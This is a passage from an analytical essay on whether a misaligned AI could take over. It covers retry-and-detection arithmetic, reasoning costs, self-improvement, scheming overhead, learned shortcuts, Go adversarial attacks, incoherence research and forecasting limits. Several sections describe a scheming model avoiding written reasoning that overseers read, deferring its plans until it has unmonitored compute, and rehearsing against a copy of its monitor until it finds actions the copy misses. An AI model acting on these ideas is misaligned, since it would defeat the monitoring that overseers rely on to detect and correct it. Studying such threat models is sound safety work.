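If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and about 460 give a 99% chance. If the chance per attempt is 0.01%, reaching 99% takes about 46,000 attempts. Even a system that usually fails on a single attempt can therefore succeed reliably if each attempt takes little compute.

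In practice the attempts aren't independent. Bradley Brown and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) by giving a model real software bugs to fix. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. By the formula, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them if every bug had been equally hard. Some bugs were evidently so hard that the model almost never fixed them. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that extra inference compute could make a small model better than one 14 times larger on problems the small model sometimes solved, but it helped very little on the hardest problems.

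The system also has to recognize which of its attempts are right. If 1% of them are right, and its check accepts all of those but also 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the answers it accepts will be wrong, however many attempts it makes.

Checking each step of a plan separately saves a lot of work. Suppose a plan has ten steps that each succeed half the time. If the system can check each step and repeat it until it succeeds, it needs an average of 20 attempts at individual steps. If it can check only the final result, it has to go through all ten steps an average of 1,024 times, which is more than 10,000 individual steps.

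None of this helps if a failed attempt leads to discovery. Let $d$ be the chance that a failure gets the system caught and stopped for good. The chance that it ever succeeds is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $d = 0.1\%$, the system eventually succeeds about 91% of the time. With $d = 1\%$ it succeeds about half the time, and with $d = 10\%$ about 9% of the time. More computing power lets the system make its attempts sooner but doesn't change these odds, unless it can use that power to rehearse in private and raise $p$.

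The steps in takeover stories differ a lot in how well they suit this approach.

| Step | Can the AI cheaply check the result? | What a failed attempt leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for software flaws on its own computers | Yes | Nothing |
| Improving AI systems as part of its job | Usually, though experiments use compute | Little, since most experiments fail anyway |
| Earning money online | Yes | A loss, which it may be able to recover |
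| Breaking into a defended network | Yes | Defenders may notice |
| Designing a weapon | Only with physical tests | Delay, and possibly suspicion |
| Persuading an employee to help | Slowly, because the employee may be pretending | The employee may report it |
| Deceiving its overseers in a safety test | Often not | Retraining or shutdown |
| Seizing power openly | Yes, but too late to be useful | People fight back |

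Repeated attempts work best for the technical preparations and worst for the steps that involve watchful people. Cotra's story is a partial exception, because Magma is careless, which keeps $d$ small.

### What current systems cost

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, timed human experts on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that took people around 110 minutes.

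In November 2026, OpenAI published more recent figures from real work at the company in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they gave the agents, so better models may explain only part of the improvement.

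AI agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models.

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices the company charges customers. In mid-August the figure was just over $600, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September. This growth fits Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. These sums depend on how much work researchers gave to agents, so they aren't the price of a task.

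A plan that needed ten tasks in a row, each with a 46% chance of success, would work only about 0.04% of the time. If the system could check each task and try it up to five times, and the attempts were independent, the plan would work about 62% of the time. But an AI with a secret plan would have to do without the help that OpenAI's researchers gave agents that got stuck. In the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded.

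The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy without deliberately planting a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every run they completed, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

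The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network or responding. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended, but no login details. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer ways in. They had no internet access. The institute regards the result as a minimum for what these models can do.

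GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, but 12 runs are too few to establish the reliability that a long plan needs. A system that succeeded 80% of the time would have a 7% chance of succeeding in all 12. The result also doesn't measure $d$, because nobody was there to catch the models. It does show that the cost of reasoning is no longer much of an obstacle to this kind of step, since $168 is less than most skilled workers earn in a day.

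Cost may still matter for scenarios with huge numbers of copies. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, running Karnofsky's 300 million copies for a year would cost about $29 trillion, roughly a quarter of the world's economic output. Running a million copies would cost about $96 billion. A developer running the copies on its own hardware would pay less, and so would an AI that stole computing power, if it could find enough.

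### The same ability gets cheaper

The curves that Ord describes show what it costs to get more out of one model at one time. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has meanwhile fallen very fast. In December 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-5.2 Pro on the same set of puzzles, and it solved 90.5% of them for $11.64 each. A year earlier, the more expensive setting of the o3 preview had scored slightly lower at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle, almost 400 times as much. That setting had used 172 times as much compute as the cheaper one to score 12 percentage points higher.

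That fall was unusually fast, but not unique. In March 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that, across several benchmarks, the price of matching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50.

Prices can fall because computing gets cheaper or because models need less of it. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, or about $10 an hour. GPT-6.2 Astra cost slightly more per hour but finished in about a third of the time, so the whole saving came from needing less work, which Sunehag calls better grasp.

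Better judgment can also reduce the number of experiments an AI needs by helping it learn more from each one. If the amount it learned per experiment doubled every three months, for example, that amount would rise sixteenfold in a year. In a takeover scenario, fewer experiments would give people fewer chances to notice what the AI is doing.

Training has become more efficient too. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, developers can match a model's performance a year later with about a third of the compute.

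If prices fell tenfold a year, the 44-millionfold cost estimated earlier for near-ideal reasoning would shrink to the original cost in a little under eight years. At Epoch's median rate, it would take about four and a half. These calculations assume that prices keep falling at either rate for years, which may not happen. They also apply only to problems that more reasoning can solve, not to those that depend on facts missing from the data. Even so, they make it risky to dismiss a scenario just because its reasoning would be too expensive at today's prices.

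Falling prices also help overseers, who can use the same models to monitor an AI's work and search their own networks for flaws. A lower price therefore doesn't by itself give the AI an advantage.

### Returns to self-improvement

If an AI can make its successors better and more efficient, it might reach near-ideal reasoning much sooner. In an earlier paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), Thorstad argues against the most extreme version of this idea, which is that self-improving systems would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

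One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find once the easiest ones have been found. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Transistor counts on chips kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies put far more people and money into the work. Each unit of research effort produced about an eighteenth as much progress in 2014 as in 1971.

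This undermines a calculation in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In one version of the growth model that Benthall also criticized, Bostrom assumes that resistance to improvement, $R$, falls as intelligence rises, so $R = 1/I$. With effort again proportional to $I$, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to $I^2$ and would become infinite after a finite time. He supports the falling $R$ by supposing that computers improved exponentially with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort rose enormously.

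But an eighteenfold fall over 43 years is only about 7% a year. AI agents could increase research effort much faster than that. OpenAI's use of them recently doubled in a month, although limited computing power will stop it from growing that fast for long. Thorstad is right that AI researchers would face the same increasingly hard problems as human researchers. Whether progress slows depends on whether the number and skill of AI researchers grow fast enough to keep up with the difficulty of those problems.

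His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI makes nine-tenths of the work instantaneous and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. OpenAI expects something like this in its own research, with people spending more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate. Computing power for experiments may become a bottleneck too.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power, since exponential growth in compute has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The evidence is correct, but how large a gain looks depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. A linear rise in rating therefore means exponentially better odds against a fixed opponent, as it did for Jones's Hex programs. In a takeover,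 the relevant measure is the odds against the opponent.

In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. A company would get the same speedup if AI made 47% of the work instantaneous and didn't speed up the rest. The Rundown AI points out that this wasn't a controlled experiment, that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most useful, and that the gains may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

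So self-improvement already has some effect, but a speedup of 1.9 is far short of an intelligence explosion. Thorstad's argument is strongest against scenarios like Bostrom's, in which one system quickly becomes far more capable than everyone else. It does little to weaken Karnofsky's scenario, which doesn't require any system to be smarter than a human.

### How much extra reasoning does scheming take?

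Hiding a goal also uses computation. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith considers models that behave well in training because they expect this to help them gain power later. Besides doing its task, such a model has to work out that doing the task serves its real goal, and watch for a chance to do something else. An honest model doesn't need this extra reasoning. Carlsmith counts this as one reason to expect less scheming, because training may favour models that don't waste computation.

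The cost depends on how the model schemes. Suppose a task takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, and the model spends 100 of them checking whether its situation has changed. Scheming then adds 0.1% to the cost, or about one cent an hour at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate. If the model spends one hour in every hundred on its secret plans, it adds about 1%. If it thinks through how its overseers would interpret every action, it might double the cost of the task, and its developers could notice that it was slow and expensive.

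Training would put only weak pressure against small amounts of extra reasoning. Suppose 1% more reasoning lowers the average reward by 0.001, while the reward for each task varies by about 0.3 for unrelated reasons. It would take roughly 90,000 tasks for the random error in the average to shrink to the size of that penalty. A large training run might include that many tasks, so the pressure could still have some effect. But if the extra reasoning helped a model gain slightly more reward by deceiving its raters, that gain would more than offset the penalty.

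The greater drawback of scheming is probably the risk of exposure. Today's models do much of their reasoning in text that overseers can read, so a schemer that plans in writing leaves evidence. It could try to plan without writing anything down, but then it would be limited to the computation inside the network and couldn't use long reasoning to improve its plan. It could also behave well and put off planning until it has unmonitored computing power. Waiting would have almost no drawbacks in itself, but the model would have to get that computing power without a detailed plan.

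## Learned shortcuts: how they work and where they fail

How well a scheming model could plan without writing anything down depends on its learned shortcuts. Shortcuts also matter for the complexity argument as a whole, because a quick learned answer may be nearly as good as one found by an enormous search.

### Doing the work in advance

Suppose a delivery company needs a new route for each driver every morning. It could run a search program each time. Alternatively, it could do most of the work in advance:

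1. It collects or invents a million lists of addresses and has the search program find a good route for each one.
2. It trains a neural network on these examples, adjusting the network slightly whenever its route differs from the program's.
3. It gives each new list to the network and uses the route that comes out of a single pass, without comparing any alternatives.

The company still pays for a million searches but spreads the cost over every later use, as a borrower amortizes a loan, which is why researchers call the method amortized reasoning.

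A system can sometimes learn how to update its beliefs by running simulations, without solving any examples first. If the system in the placeholder example simulates 100,000 jobs, about 12,000 will be tests with a placeholder name and about 4,000 will be real jobs with one. It can count them and store the result, 12,000 / 16,000 = 75%, which is what Bayes' rule gave. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman developed methods of this kind for Bayesian networks in *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (2013). Their programs learn to run each step of a model backwards, from what the system observes to what caused it. But evidence with a one-in-a-billion chance would probably never appear in the simulation, so the system would learn nothing about it.

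People seem to reuse earlier answers too. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) found that people answered a complicated question about probabilities faster if they had just answered a simpler question that formed part of it. Their answers to the simpler question also predicted their answers to the complicated one, so a mistake in the first would tend to carry over to the second.

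We can measure what a shortcut loses by comparing its answer with the exact one. If $L(y, x)$ is how bad answer $y$ is in situation $x$, $\hat{y}(x)$ is the network's answer and $y^{*}(x)$ is the best possible answer, then

$$\text{gap}(x) = L(\hat{y}(x), x) - L(y^{*}(x), x)$$

If the best route is 50 km long and the network's route is 52 km, the gap is 2 km. Training reduces the average gap on situations like those in the training data, but the average can be small even when one gap is large. If 99 routes out of 100 are perfect and the other is 50 km too long, the average gap is only half a kilometre.

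Whether a shortcut saves money depends on how often people use it. If training costs $F$, each search costs $s$ and each learned answer costs $a$, the shortcut pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{F}{s-a}$$

uses. With $10 million of training, $100 per search and $1 per learned answer, that is 10,000,000 / 99, or about 101,000 uses. If searching became cheaper and cost only $10, it would take about 1.1 million uses.

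Developers already pay to train models in programming, negotiation and planning because customers want millions of answers. Training a network only for a takeover would make little sense, since a takeover happens at most a few times. If the skills models already have carry over to a task that nobody trained them for, a misaligned AI could use those skills for its own plans with only the compute needed to run the network.

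The AI researcher Beren Millidge calls the two approaches direct and amortized optimization. Direct optimization searches for the best answer to the problem at hand, as AIXI does, and may find one unlike anything anyone has tried. An amortized system applies a mapping learned from data, so it should do best on problems similar to those it has seen. Many real systems combine the two. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of Millidge's essay, points out that a planner can use a network's learned estimates to decide which branches to skip, and can produce better data for the network to learn from.

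### Chess without search

The best-documented test of how much search a shortcut can replace is in chess. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds per move. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to produce the resulting 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a move. They then trained a neural network with 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the program uses the network to score each legal move once and plays the one with the highest score.

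The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves. It can't have memorized the solutions, since only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data. A learned shortcut can therefore capture much of what search finds, even in positions that weren't in the training data.

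Its rating against other chess programs was much lower, at 2299. People and programs on Lichess mostly play in separate groups, so the two ratings may not be comparable. But a chess master who looked at the network's games found occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more reliably than people do. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between programs, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move was rated 412 points above the network, a lead that should give it about 91% of the points in games between them.

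Making the network larger helped less and less. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points to its tournament rating, but doubling the size again added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues also gave smaller networks more layers, which allow more steps of calculation in a row, without changing the number of parameters. Results improved up to about 16 layers and then leveled off. They say it's unclear whether more scale would close the remaining gap to Stockfish.

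The network also had trouble finishing games from winning positions. When several moves all looked certain to win, it sometimes switched from one winning plan to another because it had no memory of its earlier moves, and each extra move was another chance to make a mistake. To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move whenever the network gave all of its five best moves a chance of winning above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this. So the network played nearly all of each game without search, but Stockfish helped it carry a plan through to the end, which a takeover would also require.

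The experiment doesn't show that the shortcut saves computation in chess. Ruoss and colleagues describe their networks as too slow for computer tournaments, so by the break-even rule, using them instead of Stockfish would never save enough computation to make up for their training. Shortcuts are more valuable for problems where search is much slower, or where no good search program exists.

### How search and shortcuts improve each other

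A network trained to imitate Stockfish is unlikely to become much better than Stockfish. DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaZero avoids this limit by producing its own training data. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) explains how the method works in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go.

The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Suppose it gives move A 60%, move B 30% and move C 10%. The search program uses these numbers to choose which continuations to examine, so it starts mostly with A. When it finds that A loses some stones several moves later, it turns to B. If it ends up devoting 80% of its effort to B, the program trains the network to give B about 80% before any search. It also trains the network's estimate of who will win on the actual result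 of the game. The next search starts from a better network, so it spends less time on A and can look further ahead after B.

The program repeats this over millions of games against itself. Training the strongest KataGo network of 2022 took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor. By then it could compete with top professionals without any search. Search still helps a network trained this way. In Ruoss and colleagues' chess tournament, AlphaZero was rated 1992 when it used only its estimates of who would win, and 2470 when it searched with 400 simulations per move.

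Developers train reasoning models in a similar way. A model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Even if a model solves a problem in only 5% of its attempts, enough attempts will usually produce a correct solution to train on. If training raises the success rate to 40%, the model needs far fewer attempts at similar problems, and the developer can use the freed compute on harder ones. Sunehag describes this kind of change as a move from grind to grasp.

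The loop needs a reliable way to judge results, and games, computer code and formal proofs provide one. Attempts to deceive watchful people are harder to judge and riskier to repeat.

### How simple tricks beat superhuman Go programs

The Go program KataGo trained by playing itself an enormous number of times, but this left it with a weakness that human players can easily understand. In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program that lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring.

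The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo made 4,096 "visits" per move (roughly, the number of positions it examines), a setting well above human level. But the attacker was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. It had learned to steer games into a type of position where KataGo's learned judgment was badly wrong.

More search only partly protected KataGo. The attacker still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Search relies on the network to select moves to explore and to evaluate positions, so a large gap in what the network has learned can also mislead the search.

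KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. This worked against the original attacker, but not against new ones. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the type that language models use. The table shows how often new attackers beat each defence.

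| Go program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| Same defence, December 2023 | Another ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same defence, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Same defence, May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
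| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of its games when the program made 4,096 visits per move. According to *Beyond the Board*, by the research group FAR.AI, the ring attack on the December 2023 network won 27% of games at 65,536 visits. But attackers could often find a new weakness with a small fraction of the compute that had gone into the program they attacked, and the separately trained attacker used less than 5% of that compute.

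Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that only meets opponents with its own habits may never explore certain positions. Learning to defend against one kind of ring also didn't teach KataGo to defend against others that look nearly the same to people.

These results give overseers some hope, because an AI that is better than any human on average can still have flaws that much weaker opponents can exploit. Developers can also run copies of their AI in millions of tests to look for them, much as the attackers ran KataGo. But an AI with such a flaw might take over before anyone found it. People used KataGo from 2019 and apparently never exploited its flaw until researchers trained a program to look for it.

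An AI can also use the attacks against its overseers. If another model monitors its work and the AI can get a copy of that model, it could practise on the copy privately until it found actions that the copy failed to flag. It couldn't practise this way against a government or a company's staff.

### Do longer plans make errors less coherent?

An AI may also lose track of its goal as it reasons or acts for longer. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that stories about misaligned superintelligence usually assume it will be "supercoherent", meaning that everything it does serves one goal. He proposed instead that more intelligent beings tend to behave less consistently, as people often do, and called this the hot mess theory.

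Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a version of this idea on AI models. They gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10, and a model answers 11 half the time and 15 the other half. Its average answer is 13, so the squared bias is 9. Each answer is 2 away from the average, so the variance is 4. These add up to a total error of 13, which is also the average of the squared errors, 1 and 25. Their measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of the error that comes from variance, here 4/13, or about 31%. It would be zero for a model that always answered 13.

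Hägele and colleagues used similar formulas for multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025. In every model and task they tried, error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Among attempts at the same question, the longer half were about as accurate as the shorter half, but their errors were less consistent. When they asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it answered differently almost every time.

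On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed about the same or fell as models got larger, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they improved more at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably.

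They concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, an AI would be unlikely to carry out a long secret plan, because its own actions would keep undermining it.

Critics objected first to how the paper measured incoherence. RobertM pointed out in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that a model can make almost no errors and still score as extremely incoherent. Suppose a model gives the right answer, 10, in 99.9% of cases, and otherwise answers 9 or 11 equally often. Its error-incoherence is 100% because it has no bias. A rock, which always does the same thing, would count as perfectly coherent. The measure therefore doesn't show whether an AI is reliable enough to carry out a plan.

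RobertM also argued that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal, and that the abstract gave too much weight to cases where larger models were less coherent. One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated some of the implications. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the link between size and incoherence "inconsistent" and describe the finding about longer reasoning as the most robust.

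*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers another possible explanation for that finding. For some questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long argument can make any answer look plausible. The questions themselves would then cause long attempts to produce more varied answers, whatever model was answering. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines several kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

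The measure can also miss a consistent hidden goal. An AI that wanted to sabotage its developer's software could put a different flaw in each program. Its errors would vary a lot from one attempt to the next, even though they all served the same purpose. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confidently measure hidden objectives, because their method needs a known right answer.

Varied errors would still be a problem for a plan that has to work the first time, but an AI can reduce them. Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers from up to 32 attempts and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, as theory predicts. In the example with answers of 11 and 15, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 4 to 1 and leave the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues note that an agent usually can't repeat actions in the real world. But it can think through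 a decision several times before it acts, if it has enough compute and nobody is reading its reasoning.

An organization can also be incoherent and still be powerful. One commenter on RobertM's essay said that Google is probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, but far more capable. Another commenter argued that AI companies are deliberately training models to stay on course during long tasks, so results from 2025 models may not hold for later ones.

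Other studies of long tasks have found errors that look less random. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that agents often fail in systematic ways and that their performance drops sharply as tasks get longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines the full records of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run and was usually a wrong decision or an invented fact about the state of the task. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, about 60 runs in all, no agent acted on it.

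The agents failed to update their beliefs even though the necessary evidence was available and using it would have taken little computation. The study looked only at failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents fail. But it suggests that agents don't automatically benefit from being able to retry failed steps, because they first have to notice the failure. In 31% of the runs, something flagged a problem, but no response fixed it. Developers have strong commercial reasons to fix this weakness, and any fix would also make an agent better at carrying out secret plans.

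### Can shortcuts work for a task nobody has done before?

No AI has taken over the world, so no model has learned from examples of how to do it. An AI that attempted a takeover would have to rely on skills it had learned for other purposes, and it is unclear how well these would transfer.

One answer is that a takeover consists mostly of familiar tasks. An AI might need to break into networks, earn money, persuade people, rent buildings and keep track of supplies. People do all of these things, and models learn from a vast written record of how they do them, including accounts of frauds, coups and revolutions. Developers also train models directly on professional work. Sunehag cites a February 2026 report by the training-data supplier Scale AI, which found that nearly half of its new model-training projects involved reinforcement-learning environments, where a model can practise a task and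 get feedback. A developer that wants a model to be a good manager or security tester has to teach it most of the skills listed above.

The mathematical results of 2026 are the strongest evidence that models can combine such skills in new ways. Sunehag notes that a model can score well on a test by recalling answers from its training data, but a model can't recall a proof of something nobody had proved before. To solve open problems, the models had to combine techniques in new ways, and they had presumably learned many of those techniques from other proofs.

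But the proofs needed a lot of search as well as good shortcuts. According to Sunehag, OpenAI's agents used about 130 billion output tokens for their proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, or about 13 million per agent. The agents used shortcuts to choose which ideas were worth trying, then tried a great many of them. Their success made later work easier. The next day, someone posted a paper that used a language model to examine the computer-checked version of the proof and build a further result on it.

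Mathematics is also unusually well suited to this approach, and a theorem doesn't become harder when someone tries to prove it. The results are therefore better evidence about the technical parts of a takeover than about the parts where people try to stop it.

The other answer is that the combination would be new, even if every part were familiar. Breaking into a company's network may alert its staff, which makes them harder to persuade, and a nervous helper may disrupt the schedule for everything else. An AI that had practised each skill separately would have had little practice with these effects. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on language-model agents, concludes that the agents don't reliably turn skill at the parts of a task into success at the whole. It also reports substantial progress on short, narrow tasks, which suggests that progress on the parts can outpace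 progress on the whole.

Opponents make the problem worse, because they can look for situations in which the AI's shortcuts fail. KataGo had captured and defended groups of stones in millions of games but still couldn't defend a ring. It would rarely have faced one in ordinary play, but its opponent set one up deliberately. Alert overseers could do something similar by changing their procedures, spreading false information or giving the AI tests unlike any it had seen. They would need to do this before the AI controlled too much, and they might not know that they were in a contest.

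The Go experiments also provide evidence for the other side. Wang and colleagues' attacking program, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other superhuman programs. But one of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacking program's games, understood the strategy and used it without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also beat Leela Zero, one of the two other programs, while it made 100,000 visits per move.

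The fixed strategy transferred badly, but a person who understood why it worked could adapt it to a new opponent. How well an AI's skills would transfer to a takeover may therefore depend on whether it can reason about why they work and adjust them as it goes. Current reasoning models do this to some extent in mathematics. Nobody has shown how well they do it against people who are trying to mislead them, and an AI planning a takeover couldn't measure this well either without risking exposure.

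The lack of examples matters most for a sudden strike, where the decisive step is unlike anything the AI has done before. It matters much less if AI systems gain control gradually, as in Christiano's *What failure looks like*. A system that runs part of a company gets feedback on that work, and running a slightly larger part is nearly the same task. It would have years of practice by the time it ran most of the economy.

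## How far ahead anyone can predict

An AI can't foresee an event that depends on details it can't measure, however much practice or computation it has. This limits how well it can make long plans, and some critics of takeover scenarios base their argument on this limit instead of on complexity theory.

### Why better measurements buy so little time

Suppose a weather forecast starts with a temperature error of 1°C, the error doubles every five days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 8°C. That takes three doublings, or 15 days. If $e$ is the starting error, $E$ the error that makes a forecast useless and $d$ the doubling time, the forecast lasts

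$$T = d \, \log_2 \frac{E}{e}$$

Halving the starting error extends the forecast by one doubling time, which is five days here. Instruments 1,024 times as accurate would extend it by only 50 days. Systems in which small errors grow like this are called chaotic. Once a computer can run the forecast properly, a faster one doesn't help, because the measurements don't contain the missing information. Even an ideal reasoner with the same instruments would be uncertain, though it would know exactly how uncertain it was.

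*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 study of an early computer model of the atmosphere, in which errors doubled every five days. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed a stricter kind of limit. Small errors may grow faster than large ones, because a gust of wind changes faster than a storm system. If halving the initial error extends the forecast by five days, halving it again adds two and a half, and so on, then no number of halvings can extend it by more than ten days.

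Lorenz later accepted that his 1969 model was too simple to measure the real limit on weather prediction, which newer models estimate at a little over two weeks. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues calculated in 2019 that reducing errors in the starting conditions to a tenth of today's would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days, roughly five days more than at present.

A takeover plan might depend on whether a guard calls in sick or a minister resigns, and these events may be as sensitive to small causes as the weather is. But nobody has measured how quickly prediction errors double in politics or business, so the comparison with weather suggests only roughly what kind of limit to expect. We can't use it to calculate how many months ahead an AI could plan.

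### Barak and Edelman's argument

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, then a doctoral student there, used this idea to argue against takeover. They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including hacking and parts of science, and they grant for the sake of argument that somebody could build an AI that makes and follows plans lasting years. But they deny that such an AI would have a large advantage.

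Barak and Edelman separate short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, from long-term goals, such as raising a company's value over a decade. People can judge a bridge design or a program as soon as it is finished, but they can't judge a ten-year strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. Barak and Edelman argue that by the time an AI with long-term goals tries to take over, it will have to beat people who are helped by powerful AIs with only short-term goals, not people as they are today. They conclude that takeover requires AIs with long-term goals to be far more useful than any other AIs in several key fields.

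They doubt this mainly because they expect skill to help less the further ahead a forecast looks. A sophisticated forecaster beats a simple rule of thumb by a wide margin over a few days, but far enough ahead, the future is so uncertain that both do equally badly.

If one planner correctly predicts each stage of a plan 90% of the time and another 80% of the time, and a single wrong prediction ruins the plan, the better planner's chance of success is 10 percentage points higher for a one-stage plan. With five stages, the chances are 59% and 33%, a gap of 26 points. With 20 stages they are 12% and 1%, and with 50 stages both planners almost always fail. Skill therefore adds most to the chance of success in plans of medium length, which the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock calls the "Goldilocks zone". At 20 stages, though, the better planner is still about ten times as likely to succeed,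 which could matter a lot if it has little to lose by trying.

Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. An AI adviser can explain that selling a product at a loss will win market share, and the executive can check whether it did. If an AI chief executive had a strategy too complicated to explain, the board would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman think the real world is too unpredictable for such a strategy to work, so the company with the human chief executive shouldn't be at much of a disadvantage.

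Long-term strategy is likely to be hard to learn. If a system is rewarded only for finishing a 50-step task, and each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.5% of its attempts will produce any reward to learn from. A chess program can also return to an earlier position and try another move, which isn't possible with a real company or country.

### What the Swedish test scores show

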